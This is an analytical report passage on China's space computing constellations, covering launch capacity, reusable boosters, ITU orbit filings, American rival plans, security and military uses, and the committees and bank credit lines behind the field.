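Nearly all data processing in orbit so far has been a demonstration. BUPT's computing cloud comes closest to a regular service. Users can submit a task, install software, watch it run and receive the results. More than 100 users have made hundreds of requests, an average of a few each. Global Times presents this as a step towards commercialisation, but calls the services "experimental" and mentions no prices or revenue.

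In March, ADAspace and an MIIT centre that supports small businesses launched a space computing cloud called Prometheus. Xinhua described the launch as a move from technological breakthrough to product but did not name a paying customer. ADAspace expects commercial operation of its network only by 2030, once it has about 1,000 satellites.

Zhejiang Lab's director, Wang Jian, said in July that nobody needs to rush to decide what its constellation is for, because the main value of infrastructure is the room it leaves for other people's ideas. When electricity was new, he said, nobody could imagine washing machines and refrigerators. That is a fair attitude for a non-profit laboratory with about a dozen satellites, but early power companies could already sell electric light. For space computing, the nearest equivalent is probably the quick analysis of satellite images, which needs far fewer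 satellites than either project plans to launch.

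## Can China launch enough satellites?

ADAspace wants 2,800 computing satellites in orbit by 2035, and Zhejiang Lab wants 1,000 by 2032. So far they have launched 22 between them. A shortage of rockets could hold both projects back. In 2025 China made 92 launches and placed 371 satellites in space, about four per launch.

At the April conference, the LandSpace designer Zhang Xiaodong estimated what much larger plans would require. Deploying 220,000 satellites in seven to ten years would take about 500 medium and large rockets a year, according to Tianjiang Shuo. That implies a much fuller load on each rocket:

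220,000 satellites ÷ (500 rockets × 10 years) = 44 satellites per rocket

220,000 satellites ÷ (500 rockets × 7 years) = 63 satellites per rocket

China would have to launch more than five times as often as in 2025 and carry 11 to 16 times as many satellites per launch. Carrying more satellites may be easier than launching more often. The 2025 average includes crewed flights, cargo runs to the space station and launches of single large satellites, while constellation builders pack many small satellites onto one rocket. LandSpace's Zhuque-3 can lift 18.3 tonnes to low orbit and still recover its first stage, according to Starlust's *China's LandSpace joins elite club with SpaceX, Blue Origin*. Split among 44 to 63 satellites, that allows 290 to 415 kilograms each, which is plausible for small satellites that stack flat.

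Zhang's estimate covers every constellation China might build, mostly for internet service. It probably reflects the country's filings for orbital slots, many of which may stay empty. He also works for a company that sells launches. The two computing constellations add up to 3,800 satellites, less than 2% of his total. They would need roughly 320 to 475 launches at 8 to 12 satellites per rocket, as on their two largest launches so far. That is 35 to 53 launches a year over the nine years to 2035, a large share of what China can manage now. At 44 satellites per rocket, they would need fewer than 90 launches in all.

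Large orbital data centres would need far more. The one-megawatt satellite described earlier would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes, so launching it in pieces would take two to four Zhuque-3 flights. A one-gigawatt system would take about 1,900 to 3,200 flights. That would take four to six years even if China could make 500 flights a year and used them for nothing else. The real number of flights would be higher because a rocket can carry less to a dawn–dusk orbit than to the easiest low orbits.

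### How reuse lowers the price

A rocket's first stage, or booster, lifts the vehicle through the thickest part of the atmosphere and drops away after two or three minutes. Most Chinese boosters are still discarded after one flight. LandSpace told Global Times that the first stage makes up about 70% of the cost of building a Zhuque-3, while fuel is only 1% to 3% of launch expenses (Chu, 2026, *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*).

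Bringing the booster back has a price. It has to save propellant for the return and carry landing equipment, which cuts the Zhuque-3's payload from 21 tonnes to 18.3. A rough formula shows how many flights it takes to make up for this. If a throwaway Zhuque-3 costs 100 per kilogram, and each booster flies *n* times:

cost per kilogram = (70 ÷ *n* + 30 + average overhaul cost per flight) × 21 ÷ 18.3

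The 30 pays for the upper stage and everything else the company has to build new each time. The table compares free overhauls with overhauls that cost a tenth of a new booster. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, since no Chinese company has enough experience to know the real cost.

| Flights per booster | Cost with free overhauls | Cost with paid overhauls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (recovered, never reflown) | 115 | 115 |
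| 2 | 75 | 79 |
| 5 | 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 42 | 50 |
| 20 | 38 | 46 |

Recovering a booster and never flying it again costs 15% more per kilogram than throwing it away. Most of the saving from reuse comes in the first five flights. LandSpace designed the Zhuque-3's booster for up to 20 flights, but the cost can't fall below about 34 however often the booster flies, because every launch uses up an upper stage. The formula leaves out launch sites, staff and recovery ships.

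Zhang's figures for SpaceX's Falcon 9 are within this range. He put its cost at just under $3,000 per kilogram without reuse and about $1,700 after many flights, a fall of a little over 40%.

Reuse also lets a factory support more launches. Zhang calculated that a factory making 25 throwaway rockets a year could support 50 launches in its first year of making reusable ones and nearly 100 in its second. This works if each booster flies twice a year, since the 25 boosters built in the second year would join the 25 already in service. But the factory would have to build nearly 100 upper stages in the second year, about four times as many as before.

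### Two boosters recovered in 40 days

Chinese companies tried to recover the boosters of four orbital rockets between December 2025 and August 2026, and succeeded twice. The table includes other tests and first flights of rockets meant for reuse.

| Date | Rocket and maker | Flight | First stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Zhuque-3, LandSpace | Reached orbit | Crashed near the landing pad |
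| 23 December 2025 | Long March 12A, CASC | Reached orbit | Missed the landing site |
| February 2026 | Long March 10 test vehicle, CASC | Low-altitude test | Controlled splashdown at sea |
| 3 April 2026 | Tianlong-3, Space Pioneer | Failed during ascent | Lost |
| 1 June 2026 | Long March 12B, CASC | Reached orbit | No landing attempted |
| 10 July 2026 | Long March 10B, CASC | Reached orbit | Caught in a net at sea |
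| 19 August 2026 | Zhuque-3, LandSpace | Reached orbit | Landed on its legs, later fell over |

The first Zhuque-3 booster nearly landed. It survived re-entry, steered towards the pad and restarted its engines about 3.3 kilometres up. Then the engines burned abnormally, the rocket's chief commander, Dai Zheng, said in Global Times' *Zhuque-3 chief commander reveals cause of Y1 rocket's failed recovery* (2026). For the second flight, LandSpace made the booster easier to control by using fewer engines in the landing burn, according to Li Hailun's *中国首次火箭陆地回收成功，蓝箭航天通过“第二次大考”* (2026).

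The second loss came 20 days after the first (Zhao Lei, *China launches Long March 12A carrier rocket*, 2025). One of the three engines needed for the final burn failed to restart, and the booster came down about five kilometres from its target, according to *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (2026), an investment blog article by Nexithon Technologies. CASC planned another attempt for no earlier than 3 November. Nexithon still counted only two Chinese recoveries in its article of 6 December.

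Space Pioneer's Tianlong-3 failed on the day Zhao Ce gave his speech. The failure set back constellation builders, because the company had designed the 600-tonne rocket to compete with the Falcon 9. Galactic Energy's Ceres-2 also failed in 2026, but it matters less here because it is much smaller. The company's larger Pallas-1 can carry seven tonnes, and Galactic Energy plans to reuse each booster up to 25 times. In August it was preparing Pallas-1 for a first flight with no recovery attempt, and planned to add controlled re-entry and landing over the next two or three missions, according to China Economic Net's *四十天两次回收成功，中国可回收火箭跑到哪一步了？* (2026).

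CASC made China's first booster recovery on the maiden flight of the Long March 10B. The booster slowed with its engines and steered with fins, as a Falcon 9 does, but instead of landing on legs, it used hooks on its sides to catch cables strung across a ship. The cables save weight on the rocket and absorb some of the shock, but shift part of the cost to equipment at sea. The recovery ship is 144 metres long and displaces about 25,000 tonnes, and it also needs tugs, tracking stations and a port, as the WeChat publication Fanshang (反熵, 2026) points out in *第一已经没了，朱雀三号和长十二甲为何还要再战？*.

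LandSpace recovered its booster on land 40 days later. Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026) called the mission a complete success, but the booster, which landed upright about 390 kilometres from the launch site, caught fire around its base and fell at least four hours later. Space Daily's *China's LandSpace stuck the landing on 19 August* (2026) says the fire may have weakened a leg, or engineers may have brought the booster down on purpose because it was too dangerous to approach. LandSpace had not published an explanation by the end of August. Nexithon, citing the specialist publication China in Space, says the recovery team toppled the booster deliberately, which damaged its tanks but protected the engines.

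### From recovery to reuse

A recovered booster has been through intense heat, vibration and the shock of landing. Before it can fly again, engineers must find out which parts have worn, replace some of them and test the rest. They must also work out how many more flights each part can take, which they can learn only by flying boosters repeatedly.

LandSpace has done this for the engines. After the August landing, the company took all nine off the booster and sent them to its plant in Huzhou. Workers examined key parts, replaced or tightened some fasteners, and fired the engines on a test stand for about 185 seconds at different power levels. On 20 November, LandSpace said all nine had passed. Jiao Yamin, who heads planning at Huzhou, told Global Times that the hardest decision was how much to take apart. The company hopes eventually to do only a simple test at the landing site before the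 next flight.

The engines are probably the hardest part to requalify, so this is progress. But if the booster's tanks are as badly damaged as Nexithon reports, the engines will have to fly on another stage. That would save money but wouldn't show that a whole booster can fly twice. LandSpace would need a cleaner landing before it could attempt a full reflight. In April, Zhang hoped to recover a booster in the first half of the year and reuse one in the fourth quarter.

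CASC's booster is a better candidate. Officials expected it to fly again by the end of 2026 after inspection, repairs and retesting, according to Fu and He's *长征十号乙火箭首飞成功，回收成功！* (2026). CASC may also have a steady supply of used boosters, because the Long March 10B uses the same first stage as the Long March 10A, which will carry astronauts and cargo to China's space station. A booster could therefore fly a government mission first and launch commercial satellites later, as China News Service's *长十系列火箭接连亮相* (2026) describes.

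Neither recovered booster had flown again by 6 December. This is not alarming, since SpaceX took 15 months from its first booster landing, in December 2015, to its first reflight.

The time between flights will matter as much as the first reflight. If every overhaul took three months, as LandSpace's engine work did, a booster could fly about four times a year at most, and 500 launches a year would require at least 125 boosters in service. With a one-month turnaround, about 42 would be enough.

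### A target of $3,000 per kilogram

LandSpace aims to bring the launch cost of its Zhuque-3 rocket below 20,000 yuan ($3,000) per kilogram. That price would be a large improvement for Chinese satellite companies, but still far above the level at which large orbital data centres might be economical.

| Launch | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|
| China at present | 7,000–14,000 |
| Falcon 9, list price | 3,360 |
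| Zhuque-3, LandSpace's target | Below 3,000 |
| Falcon 9 after many flights, Zhang's estimate of the cost | 1,700 |
| Google's threshold for orbital data centres | 200 |

Some of these figures are costs and others are prices, which include a profit. SpaceX could charge far less than its list price if a competitor forced it to, so reaching $3,000 would not necessarily make LandSpace cheaper than SpaceX. The target seems achievable, though. By the rough formula above, flying each booster five to ten times would cut the cost by about half, and the Zhuque-3's steel body and higher production might provide the rest of the saving.

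Reusing only the booster won't bring the price down to $200 per kilogram. At that price, a Zhuque-3 flight with a full load of 18.3 tonnes would have to cost less than $3.7 million, compared with up to $55 million at the target price. The upper stage discarded on each flight would probably cost more than $3.7 million by itself. SpaceX's Starship is meant to solve this problem by reusing both stages. There is no sign that the reusable heavy-lift rocket in the Outline will be flying cheaply before 2030.

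LandSpace's target price would be low enough for on-orbit processing. Launching a 300-kilogram satellite costs roughly $2.1 million to $4.2 million at today's Chinese prices and would cost at most $900,000 at LandSpace's target. An operator with a few dozen imaging satellites could afford either price if customers paid well for quick results. The lower price would let it replace satellites more often and adopt better chips as they became available.

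### Waiting behind the internet constellations

Chinese computing satellites have to compete for rockets with at least three internet constellations. *A Match Made Under Heaven*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the constellations' plans with what they had launched by the end of 2025.

| Constellation | Planned satellites | Launched by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guowang | 12,992 | 136 |
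| Thousand Sails (Qianfan) | More than 15,000 | 108 |
| Honghu | Nearly 10,000 | 2 test satellites |

These plans come to about 38,000 satellites, ten times as many as ADAspace and Zhejiang Lab want. China would need a century to launch them at the 2025 rate. Guowang and Thousand Sails have state backing and already accounted for about half of the satellites and other payloads China launched that year. SpaceX's Starlink had more than 8,000 working satellites by then, so the operators of both Chinese networks are under pressure to catch up.

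New rockets are also launching satellites for the same customers. Liu (2026) reports in *首飞即成功的“长十二乙火箭”有哪些新看点？* that the Long March 12B can lift at least 20 tonnes and carried the tenth batch of Thousand Sails satellites on its first flight. CASC did not try to land the booster, according to Space Daily's *In June 2026, China rolled its brand-new Long March 12B* (2026). On 9 November, a Long March 12 launched the 29th group of satellites for China's state satellite internet network, according to People's Daily Online's Japanese edition (2026) in *運搬ロケット「長征12号」、衛星インターネット低軌道衛星29組の打ち上げに成功*. LandSpace's August flight carried a prototype satellite for Honghu, a constellation that belongs to an associated company, so computing firms may have to wait behind their own supplier's satellites.

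China's launch rate has not yet risen sharply. The Long March 10B's flight on 10 July was the 657th by a Long March rocket, and the flight on 11 November was the 677th, according to Xinhua's *China launches new satellite into space* (2026). Twenty launches in four months is about 60 a year. Private companies add to that, but the total is still far below 500. LandSpace wants to be able to launch its Zhuque-3 rocket 20 times a year by 2027, and China would need 25 programmes of that size to meet Zhang's estimate.

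More launch pads should help. Two at the commercial spaceport in Hainan should be ready by the end of 2026, according to Wu and Ma (2026) in *技术多元、应用牵引、协同共生*, a Xinhua report on a commercial space conference. If rocket reuse becomes routine in 2027 or 2028, launches could grow quickly in the last years of the five-year plan. Even then, the internet constellations could take up several hundred extra launches before leaving much room for anyone else.

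Computing companies can avoid part of the queue by putting their processors on other operators' satellites. An internet or imaging satellite that already has a place on a rocket could carry a modest computer with little extra weight. That would be enough for on-orbit processing, but an orbital data centre is too large to fit on a satellite built for another purpose, so its operator would still have to wait for separate launches.

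## What part do rivalry and security play?

Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* (2026) describes China as a country "with ample excess electricity", which makes orbital data centres an odd priority. China is pursuing them partly because its officials see space computing as more than a business.

At the April conference, Yu Guobin of the space agency CNSA gave two strategic reasons for space computing, in addition to the limits of data centres on the ground. According to Yang's April article, he said that space computing would help China seize strategic resources in space and give it more say (话语权) in space affairs. He also said it was urgently needed to build a global computing network that serves national strategy.

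The "resources" are presumably orbits and radio frequencies. Yu's examples of uses for the global network were peaceful, such as disaster relief, shipping and polar research, but it could also give China influence abroad. *Orbital geopolitics*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank on China, says the operator of the Thousand Sails internet constellation already works with six countries, including Brazil and Pakistan. A government that relied on China for computing as well as internet access would find it harder to switch supplier, and the same is true of customers of American satellite companies.

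Lu Jianhua, the Tsinghua professor at the conference, did not want a race. He said China should not simply copy Elon Musk's path, and he wanted it to work on AI chips for space and fast links with the ground instead of launching more and more satellites.

### How a country claims an orbit

Countries coordinate satellite frequencies and orbits through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Operators can't apply themselves, so their governments file for them. The government first sends a short notice describing the planned network, then a more detailed request for coordination with countries whose satellites might suffer interference. Later filers generally have to work around earlier ones, so filing early is an advantage even if the satellites are years away.

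A filing doesn't oblige a country to build anything. dev.ua's *China wants to deploy a giant constellation of nearly 200,000 satellites* notes that a filing may reserve a priority date but doesn't give permission to deploy. To keep its claim, the operator must launch the first satellite within seven years and complete the constellation within 14, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit*. It must also launch a tenth and then half of the satellites by deadlines in between. An operator that falls behind risks losing some of its rights but pays no fine.

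MERICS says Guowang and Thousand Sails must each have 10% of their satellites in orbit by the end of 2026 to keep their full rights. Together they would need about 2,800 satellites, and they had launched 244 by the end of 2025. Guowang's deadline may be later than MERICS thinks, because China filed for it in 2020 and the 10% deadline normally comes nine years after filing.

Supporters of space computing often use this system to argue for speed. Li Ye, who heads a Shanghai industry association, said that low orbit had only about 100,000 usable places for satellites, and that early deployment had strategic value because countries get them first-come, first-served. Zhang, in *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?*, reports the remark from a discussion held by the business news outlet Yicai. But low orbit has no fixed capacity, because the number of satellites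 that fit depends on their frequencies, their spacing and how well operators avoid each other. China's own filings in December 2025 were for twice the number Li gave.

The argument also suits internet satellites better than orbital data centres, because internet satellites need a lot of radio spectrum to reach their users. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, Shi and Christensen (2026) of the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, found that American applicants plan to send most of their data by laser through existing or planned communications constellations. They point out that ITU coordination deals with radio interference and doesn't fully cover such systems.

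Physical room may be scarcer than frequencies for these satellites. Most of the orbital data centres on Shi and Christensen's list would use dawn–dusk or similar orbits, and the ITU does not ration the space there. Launching early would help, since later arrivals would have to steer around satellites already in place, but a filing alone would not secure that advantage.

### Two constellations of 96,714 satellites

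In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations, according to Chinascope's *China Submits Record 203,000 Satellite Applications to ITU*. Two of them, CTC-1 and CTC-2, would have 96,714 satellites each, together over 95% of the total. isstracker.pl's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* adds that each would have 3,660 orbital planes, with about 26 satellites per plane. China has sent the detailed coordination request for CTC-1, but only the short notice for CTC-2.

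The applicant is the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation in Hebei province. Hill describes it in *Weekly Wrap*, a column on spectrum policy, as a consortium of universities and companies that had no website and registered only on 30 December. The ITU documents listed the operator as a "new operating agency".

If the 14-year limit applies to both constellations, China would have until the end of 2039 to complete them. It would need to launch an average of 13,800 satellites a year, 37 times as many as it launched in 2025. Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, a legal commentary in the trade publication SatNews, concludes that the filings are not a near-term deployment plan. China's national radio regulation centre calls such filings a routine step that must come two to seven years before launch, according to Altagrove's *China with recent ITU filings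 for 200000 satellites calls for greater transparency*. Grey and the centre can both be right, because filing is routine and filing for far more satellites than anyone can launch is an easy way to keep options open.

Nothing published so far connects the two constellations to space computing. IEEE ComSoc lists their purposes as broadband, data relay and positioning, and says no other details have been confirmed. Relay satellites could one day carry data for computing satellites, but the filings are not evidence that China plans 200,000 orbital data centres.

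### The American plans

American companies have announced much larger computing constellations than Chinese ones. The table shows the three best-known projects.

| Project | Satellites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | Up to 1 million | Approved on 25 November |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | Application filed, no approval announced |
| Suncatcher (Google and Planet) | 81 in a published design | Prototype due by 2027 |

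Two start-ups, Starcloud and Cowboy Space, have applied for another 108,000 satellites between them. The American plans add up to about 300 times as many satellites as ADAspace, Zhejiang Lab and Orbital Chenguang want.

At the end of January, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies in the United States. The FCC's approval gave the company national permission to operate. China's December filings, which are sometimes compared with that approval, are international placeholders for networks that may have no funding or design.

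The deadlines are similar, though. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Launching a million satellites in 14 years would mean almost 200 a day, not counting replacements. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the size of each satellite as 70 to 75 metres.

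SpaceX was more cautious with investors. In its stock market filing, which Shi and Christensen quote, the company describes "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" and warns of possible delays to the Starship rocket. SpaceX's figure of one million, like the Chinese figure, is best read as an upper limit, although SpaceX has much more launch capacity.

Blue Origin is further behind. Its data would travel through TeraWave, a communications constellation that the company hopes to start deploying in late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026). Shi and Christensen noted in May that Blue Origin had never operated satellites of its own. Google's plan is the smallest and, for now, mainly an experiment to test whether its AI chips and laser links work in orbit.

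Rivalry with China helps these projects too. Applicants told the FCC that quick approval would make American industry more competitive. When the FCC approved Starmind, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said America was "leading the world into the era of super intelligence" (Newsweek, *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, 2026). By July, Zhao Ce in China had called space computing a key field of rivalry between great powers. Officials in each country can now cite the other's plans as a reason to hurry, even if those plans are never carried out.

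### Is China in the top tier?

Xie Lina of CAICT said China is in the world's top tier because it was the first to network computing satellites in orbit. The claim is reasonable for satellites built mainly for computing. ADAspace and Zhejiang Lab have 22 of these in orbit, and three of Zhejiang Lab's satellites have shared a task. Starcloud had launched a single demonstration satellite by May.

In the same month as Xie's claim of a "first", however, Network World's *Space data-center news* (2026) described Kepler Communications, a Canadian company, as operating the largest computing cluster in orbit. ADAspace has since raised its capacity about tenfold with its October launch, so China may now lead in size as well.

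China leads in space computing by perhaps a year or two, but the field is very small, and an American company could erase that lead with a few launches. The United States is far ahead in what is needed to expand. SpaceX alone has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek, while MERICS counted just over 1,100 for all of China in August 2025. SpaceX also has years of experience reusing boosters and running thousands of laser-linked satellites at once.

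### Jamming and data security

The likeliest reason why space computing would resist interference, as Zhao said it would, is that short messages are easier to protect than long ones. Suppose a satellite has a radio channel that can carry 10 million signal pulses a second. If it needs to send only 1,000 bits a second, it can spread each bit over many pulses:

10,000,000 pulses ÷ 1,000 bits = 10,000 pulses per bit

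The receiver adds the pulses together, so a jammer would need roughly 10,000 times as much power to drown out the message as it would if every pulse carried a separate bit. A satellite that has already reduced its images to a list of positions can get the list through, whereas sending the raw images would take the whole channel and leave no such margin. Laser links also help, because a jammer would have to get its light into the receiver's narrow field of view.

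Yang Liang's argument about data security makes the most sense for data collected far from China. MERICS reports that Chinese experts see their country's lack of control over ground networks abroad as a reason to build its own network in space. A satellite over the Atlantic could process its images and send the results home through other Chinese satellites, without using a foreign ground station or cable. A company in Shanghai whose data never leaves the country could protect it just as well in a well-guarded building.

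Satellite constellations are not automatically secure. NSDPI explains that a constellation can split sensitive data across satellites, so that a hacker who breaks into one learns little, but it notes that every additional satellite is another possible way in for hackers. Anyone with a good telescope or radar can track the satellites, and several countries have shown that they can destroy satellites.

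### Military use

A model that finds fishing boats in satellite images can be trained to find warships, and a missile crew needs quick results even more than a coastguard does. On-orbit processing is therefore useful to any modern military, whatever its developers intend.

The Outline openly links commercial spaceflight to defence. The commercial space item in Box 3 calls for research on active defence in space (太空主动防御) and the control of swarms (群体智能操控), and for better tracking of threats there. It doesn't define active defence, which could cover anything from dodging an approaching satellite to disabling it. Both technologies would benefit from onboard computers, since a satellite under attack can't wait hours for instructions from the ground. Chapter 56 adds that major infrastructure should fully meet defence requirements and that new civilian technology should reach the armed forces quickly.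 The chapter doesn't mention space computing, but a large state-backed constellation would be hard to exempt from these requirements.

USCC's *The Final Frontier*, written by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says about 510 of the 1,060 Chinese satellites in orbit at the end of 2024 were capable of surveillance and reconnaissance. The commission argues that China's policy of military-civil fusion erases the line between military and civilian space activities. European analysts at MERICS say Starlink's role in the war in Ukraine surprised the Chinese military and made it more eager for a constellation of its own. Private ownership is also weak evidence that a company is independent of the state. In a sample of 100 Chinese space companies, MERICS found that only 24% had disclosed no state-linked funding.

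Most of this evidence concerns imaging and internet satellites, but NSDPI says that the Three-Body constellation integrates orbital computing into China's military and intelligence strategy. It cites the design, which spreads work over many satellites so that no single strike can disable the constellation. The design alone is weak evidence of military use, because it also makes sense for a civilian operator worried about breakdowns, and Starlink uses it too. The tasks Zhejiang Lab has published involve fires, bodies of water and gamma-ray bursts. Military work would probably stay secret, so the published list doesn't rule it out.

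The Chinese government says it uses space for peaceful purposes and opposes an arms race there. Its record weakens that claim, particularly a 2007 weapons test that destroyed a satellite and left a large field of debris. According to MERICS, the government has also complained that Starlink raises the risk of collisions and could crowd out developing countries. Chinese worries about American satellites have some basis, since SpaceX sells a military version of Starlink called Starshield and Ukraine's army has relied on the ordinary one. NSDPI suggests that orbital data centres could analyse images and classify signals for American national security.

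Outsiders will struggle to tell civilian computing satellites from military ones because the difference may lie in the software. Operators in both countries can upload a new model after launch, and a satellite that mapped floods last week would look the same from the ground if it started searching for ships.

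## Who has acted since April 2026, and with what money?

Zhao announced no project or budget, so others have had to supply both. Several new bodies can set standards, share test equipment and bring suppliers together, but the money for constellations has to come from companies, banks and governments.

### Committees for networks and for hardware

The Space Computing Professional Committee, founded at the April conference, belongs to an industry body that CAICT initiated. *China's first Space Computing Professional Committee established* (Ma, 2026) lists senior academics, companies, research institutions and financial organisations among the committee's members. They plan to work on AI chips for satellites, laser links, cooling and solar power. They will also draft standards for equipment, protocols, software, power supply and certification, and test applications in pilot projects. These plans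 closely resemble the tasks in Zhao's speech.

In China, an industry group can publish standards, but companies choose whether to follow them. Voluntary standards would still be useful, because if ADAspace and Zhejiang Lab adopted the same protocol for laser links, their satellites could share work and a manufacturer could sell the same terminal to both. The committee can host negotiations over standards, but it can't make anyone replace equipment already in orbit, and its published tasks don't include funding satellites.

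A second committee met for the first time on 3 June. SpaceNews' *China builds institutional framework for space computing push* reports that the committee belongs to the China Computer Industry Association and works under the guidance of MIIT's electronics department. More than 100 organisations had applied to join, including makers of radiation-tolerant chips and launch companies. Its chairman is Wang Jianyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

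SpaceNews describes the June committee as more focused on hardware and the April committee as concerned with standards, applications and links between space and the ground. It says overlapping bodies are typical of Chinese industrial policy because different parent organisations oversee different parts of an industry. The split also matches the September sector plans, in which communications officials took on research and electronics officials took on suppliers. A chipmaker already deals with the electronics department, so a committee there makes sense.

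But the April committee also plans to work on chips, cooling and solar power, and to write standards for equipment. The committees overlap in these fields, and a supplier could have to satisfy two sets of standards. An association for small businesses also has a space computing committee. It helped to host a Shanghai forum in September, along with an MIIT centre for small businesses, according to Jiang Qingling (2026), in *打造吉瓦级天基计算星座，“明珠星座计划”正式启动*. Several parts of the ministry probably wanted a role in a fashionable field, since division of labour alone does not easily explain three committees.

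Shared leaders may reduce the friction. Wang Jianyu also chairs a space computing committee in Zhejiang province, according to a Hangzhou newspaper report (Lou, 2026). He told the newspaper that processing satellite images in orbit would be more efficient. He was more guarded about computing in orbit for users on the ground, saying it would make sense in the longer term if solar power became cheaper in space than on Earth.

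### The space agency's study

CNSA's feasibility study could lead to a state-owned constellation. Xinhua's *China starts feasibility study for space-based intelligent computing constellation* (2026) reports that officials had held a kick-off meeting and expert panels by the April conference. It also calls the study a "pre-project assessment", in which officials examine the technology, cost and likely users before deciding whether to approve a project.

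Xinhua attributes the study to the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, which supervises China's defence industry, and identifies Yu Guobin by his post there, not at CNSA. The two agencies share a director, and China uses the CNSA name for civil space work. The attribution is therefore weak evidence of a military purpose, but it means the officials assessing the constellation also deal with the armed forces' suppliers.

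CNSA had not announced any outcome of the study by early December. Eight months is not long for such a study, and the agency never gave a deadline. The study doesn't commit the government to building anything, and officials could still recommend a few more test satellites or nothing at all.

CNSA's director, Shan Zhongde, met 14 commercial space companies in Beijing in April. Ma (2026), in *China accelerates commercial space push, eyeing in-space manufacturing*, reports that the meeting called for early preparations for space computing, one-stop approvals and "closed-loop business models". In a closed-loop model (商业闭环), customers pay enough to cover a company's costs and fund its next satellites. Yu's agency was therefore telling companies to find paying customers for space computing in the same month that he presented it as a strategic necessity.

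### A company plus an alliance

Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026) reported in early June that the city had approved a centre led jointly by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) and companies in the field. The centre opened in Haidian, Beijing's university district, on 29 June. It is run by a company, Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian Technology. An alliance of universities, state-owned enterprises and private firms is supposed to supply partners and users.

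The centre presented more on its first day than either committee did. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) describes two new ground stations, in Beijing and Hefei, and an open-source framework for satellite operating systems with common interfaces for programmers. A trial version of an online platform connects satellites, ground stations and simulators. Companies could use it to test a chip or program in orbit without paying for a whole satellite, which would especially help start-ups.

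The alliance had 108 "initial prospective members", so it is unclear how many had joined. The centre has 30 expert advisers. Its published functions are research, shared testing, standards and finding uses for the results, but not paying for a constellation. One of its research topics is "tokenized operations", presumably a way to charge for computing by the token, as AI companies on Earth do.

Yizhuang, the development zone that hosted the April conference, has been setting up its own centre. cislunarspace.cn's *Beijing Yizhuang convenes space-computing symposium with BOE, Galaxy Space, LandSpace and others* (2026) describes a closed-door meeting on 3 June, days after the zone registered a research institute and hours before the city unveiled the Haidian project. The institute plans to work through CAICT's committee and also calls its model "company + alliance", according to cislunarspace.cn's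 *Beijing Space Intelligence Computing Research Institute Registered in Beijing Yizhuang* (2026).

Haidian has the universities and Yizhuang has many of the factories, so the two could complement each other. But both want to coordinate the whole supply chain, and having two coordinators in the same city makes each less useful.

In June, Beijing approved a laboratory that CAICT will run with the company Leike Defense and two universities, TMTPost reported. They will work on system design, chips, computing platforms and algorithms. CAICT now helps to organise the industry, develops technology for it and tests companies' products. These roles could conflict if the institute has to judge a product built on its own research.

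Wang Zheng reports that more than ten firms, including LandSpace, the satellite maker Galaxy Space and the telecoms company ZTE, have already taken on projects from a published list of ten technical problems. Companies volunteer for problems on such lists, so the organisers can divide the research among firms without owning their factories.

### What a 57.7-billion-yuan credit line is worth

On 20 April, Orbital Chenguang announced 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) in financing, the largest sum attached to space computing in China. China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* lists 12 banks, including the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) calls the money "financing commitments".

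Both descriptions are too strong. Shanghai Securities News, in *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*, reports that the company had signed strategic credit agreements with the banks or obtained letters of intent from them. Such a credit agreement usually sets a ceiling on what a bank may lend. When the company wants money, the bank examines the particular project and can ask for collateral, evidence of future income or a third-party guarantee, or refuse to lend. A letter of intent commits the bank to even less. Shanghai Securities News gives only a combined total, so the share covered by signed agreements is unknown.

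Orbital Chenguang would also have to repay whatever it borrowed. At an illustrative interest rate of 3%, borrowing the full amount would cost about 1.7 billion yuan a year in interest. The company was founded in late 2024 and is still testing its technology, so it has no obvious way to pay that.

The credit lines are still a useful signal, because most of the banks are state-owned or closely linked to the state and would be unlikely to put their names to a project that the authorities disliked. Other investors may have noticed the credit lines, since Orbital Chenguang announced three rounds of share sales in three months. China in Space says the company did not disclose how much it raised in April. Funds belonging to the city of Beijing invested in May, and the venture capital arm of the internet company Baidu joined in June. These investments are much smaller than the credit lines, but they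 are better evidence of commitment because shareholders may never get their money back.

### From one server to a gigawatt

Orbital Chenguang grew out of the Astro-future Institute of Space Technology in Beijing, which controls it. In November 2025, city officials presented the institute's plan for data centres in a dawn–dusk orbit 700 to 800 kilometres up. The table combines details from Shanghai Securities News and Tang's *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center* (2025).

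| Period | Work | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Solve power and cooling problems; build a first constellation to process data from space | 200 kilowatts and 1,000 POPS |
| 2028–2030 | Learn to assemble data centres in orbit; start computing for users on the ground | 400,000 POPS |
| 2031–2035 | Mass-produce satellites and join them together in orbit | Data centres of about 1 gigawatt each |

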